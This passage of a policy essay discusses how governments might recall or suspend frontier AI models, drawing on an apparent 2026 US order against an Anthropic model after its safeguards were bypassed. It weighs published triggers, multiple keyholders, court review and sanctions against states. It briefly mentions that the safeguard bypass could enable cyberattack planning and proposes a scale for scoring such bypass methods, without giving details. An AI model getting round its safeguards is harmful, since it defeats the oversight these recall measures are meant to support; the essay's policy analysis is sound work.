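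Expiring licenses would limit how long a copied model could run on licensed chips, but 25 H100s can hold a two-terabyte model, and anyone could probably find 25 unlicensed chips. So a relying party has to prevent weights from being copied, though with chips it can often wait for evidence before responding.

Even the June order was too slow to rule out some kinds of misuse. Fable 5 was available for three days, and someone who knew how to get around its safeguards could have planned a cyberattack in an afternoon.

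### Who should hold the switch

There is a good case for letting a government act fast, because a company loses money when it switches off its best model, and the government may have intelligence about attackers that it can't share with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company thought the June order failed that standard.

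Foreign governments worry more about who gives the order. At a lunch during the G7 summit that month, Mondaq reports, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, that would hurt US AI companies and the economies that depend on them. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he thought it was a "good thing" that US officials recognized the danger, but called the response "strictly nationalist". He also promised more money for France's AI industry.

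The order cut off people who were using the model for defense. According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries had access to Mythos 5, in fields such as energy, water and health care. More than 120 security specialists signed a letter of protest. At the summit, several delegations discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partner" status that would have restored access for allies, but they reached no agreement.

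Macron's warning also implies that each abrupt recall of a hosted model could make future recalls harder, because it gives customers who fear losing access to American models more reason to switch to Chinese open-weight ones. Those models run on the customers' own machines, and nobody can switch them off. Switching would not remove every risk, however. According to Mondaq, Chinese models carry their own legal risks, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

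Another complaint is that the criteria for access are unpublished. An executive order in June told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a process in which developers voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that such reviews are reasonable but objects that the White House intends to keep the framework secret. When she wrote in August, about 100 organizations had approved access to restricted models, but nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

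Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's ban in court when the June order arrived, and a federal judge later ruled that the ban was unlawful punishment for the company's criticism. This doesn't show that the Commerce Department also meant to punish Anthropic. But without published criteria, outsiders have no good way to tell whether a decision was made for security or political reasons.

Mondaq argues that US restrictions on AI take effect instantly, while reversals are slow or require a lawsuit. Its examples only partly support this. In April 2025, BIS barred Nvidia by private letter from selling its H20 chip to China without a license, then reversed its position in July without a lawsuit. The June order lasted 18 days. Still, Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge over the H20 letter, so even a short restriction can be expensive for a company that has broken no rule.

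### How the proposed safeguards would have worked in June

**Published triggers** would let a developer know in advance what could lead to a recall. De Mooy suggests that the government publish general thresholds and keep its detailed tests secret, as it has long done for encryption. One possible threshold is the amount of computing used in training, because it is easy to measure before a model exists. The example run of 5 × 10^26 operations would exceed both the 10^26 threshold in earlier US rules and the 10^25 threshold in the EU's AI Act. But De Mooy considers computing only a first screen, since a developer can make a model more capable with relatively little extra training.

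The June case was about a failed safeguard, so a computing threshold would not have settled it. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale that fits the case better. They would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. But Anthropic's review of the evidence with the government and other partners took about two weeks, so a government that had to wait for the score could not have acted fast.

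Published triggers also can't cover every danger. A government would want an exception for emergencies, and could then use it whenever it liked. The United States has become less explicit about weights, and its next order will probably be another private letter. A January 2025 rule required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the government never enforced it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed this requirement.

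Several keyholders would stop one official from acting alone, but in June they would have made little difference. Anthropic is an American company, and the US government could have ordered it to shut down its service even if the other keyholders objected. A French keyholder could protect French users only if a copy of the model ran outside the United States. That copy would be harder for the US government to recall, and it would give thieves another target.

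Keyholders could still help decide how long a suspension lasts. For example, one official could suspend a model for 72 hours, and any extension would need the votes of three of the five keyholders. In the June case, the 72 hours would have run out on the evening of June 15, the day Anthropic's technical staff met with Commerce officials. This limit seems too short for a complicated case, so a week might be better.

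De Mooy similarly proposes a maximum length for pre-release reviews. After that, the developer could release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and states its reasons. This is a good default for hosted models, because the government can cut off access again within hours, but a bad one for publishing weights, because publication can't be undone.

**Courts** are better at ending a bad recall than at preventing one. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge blocked parts of the government's action after 27 days, and the final ruling took six months. An appeals court then upheld the designation under a different law. The June order ended before a lawsuit would normally produce a judgment. Judges could review recalls sooner if the law required the government to get approval from an on-call judge before acting, as police do for urgent search warrants, or to seek approval within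 a few days afterward.

Courts also can't do much about a threat. Lutnick's June 30 letter left Anthropic without a restriction to challenge, but the company knows he could restore one, so it may agree to requests that a court would not have let the government impose.

### When the holder is a state

Enforcement against a company ultimately relies on police and courts. A state controls its own, and can seize every chip on its territory, including foreign-owned ones. Other governments then have to rely on measures that don't need its consent, and agreeing on them adds to the decision time.

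Cutting off new chips is among the easier measures to agree on, but it takes effect slowly. If 5% of a state's 100,000 chips failed each year and it could not replace them, then after one year the example run would take 152 days instead of 145. Sanctions on banks and exports hurt sooner, but they only give the state a reason to stop. The United States has said it may use import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Such pressure works best on countries that need the American market, and China can resist it much better than Malaysia can.

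Sabotage or a military strike could stop a training run immediately. But either could start a war, especially with a nuclear-armed state, and neither would recover weights already copied elsewhere. The threat of either is therefore most credible against weak states, but the largest numbers of chips are in the United States and China.

Governments can decide faster by agreeing on the penalty in advance. Under the 2015 deal with Iran, a formal complaint from a participant would bring back United Nations sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote but not the return of the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

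An AI agreement could copy the procedure so that neither the United States nor China could veto penalties against itself. But by the time sanctions on Iran returned, Iran had already enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. Penalties in an AI agreement would also have to take effect well before the holder could finish a training run. They would be more reliable if some of the chips were in a third country that had agreed to switch them off.
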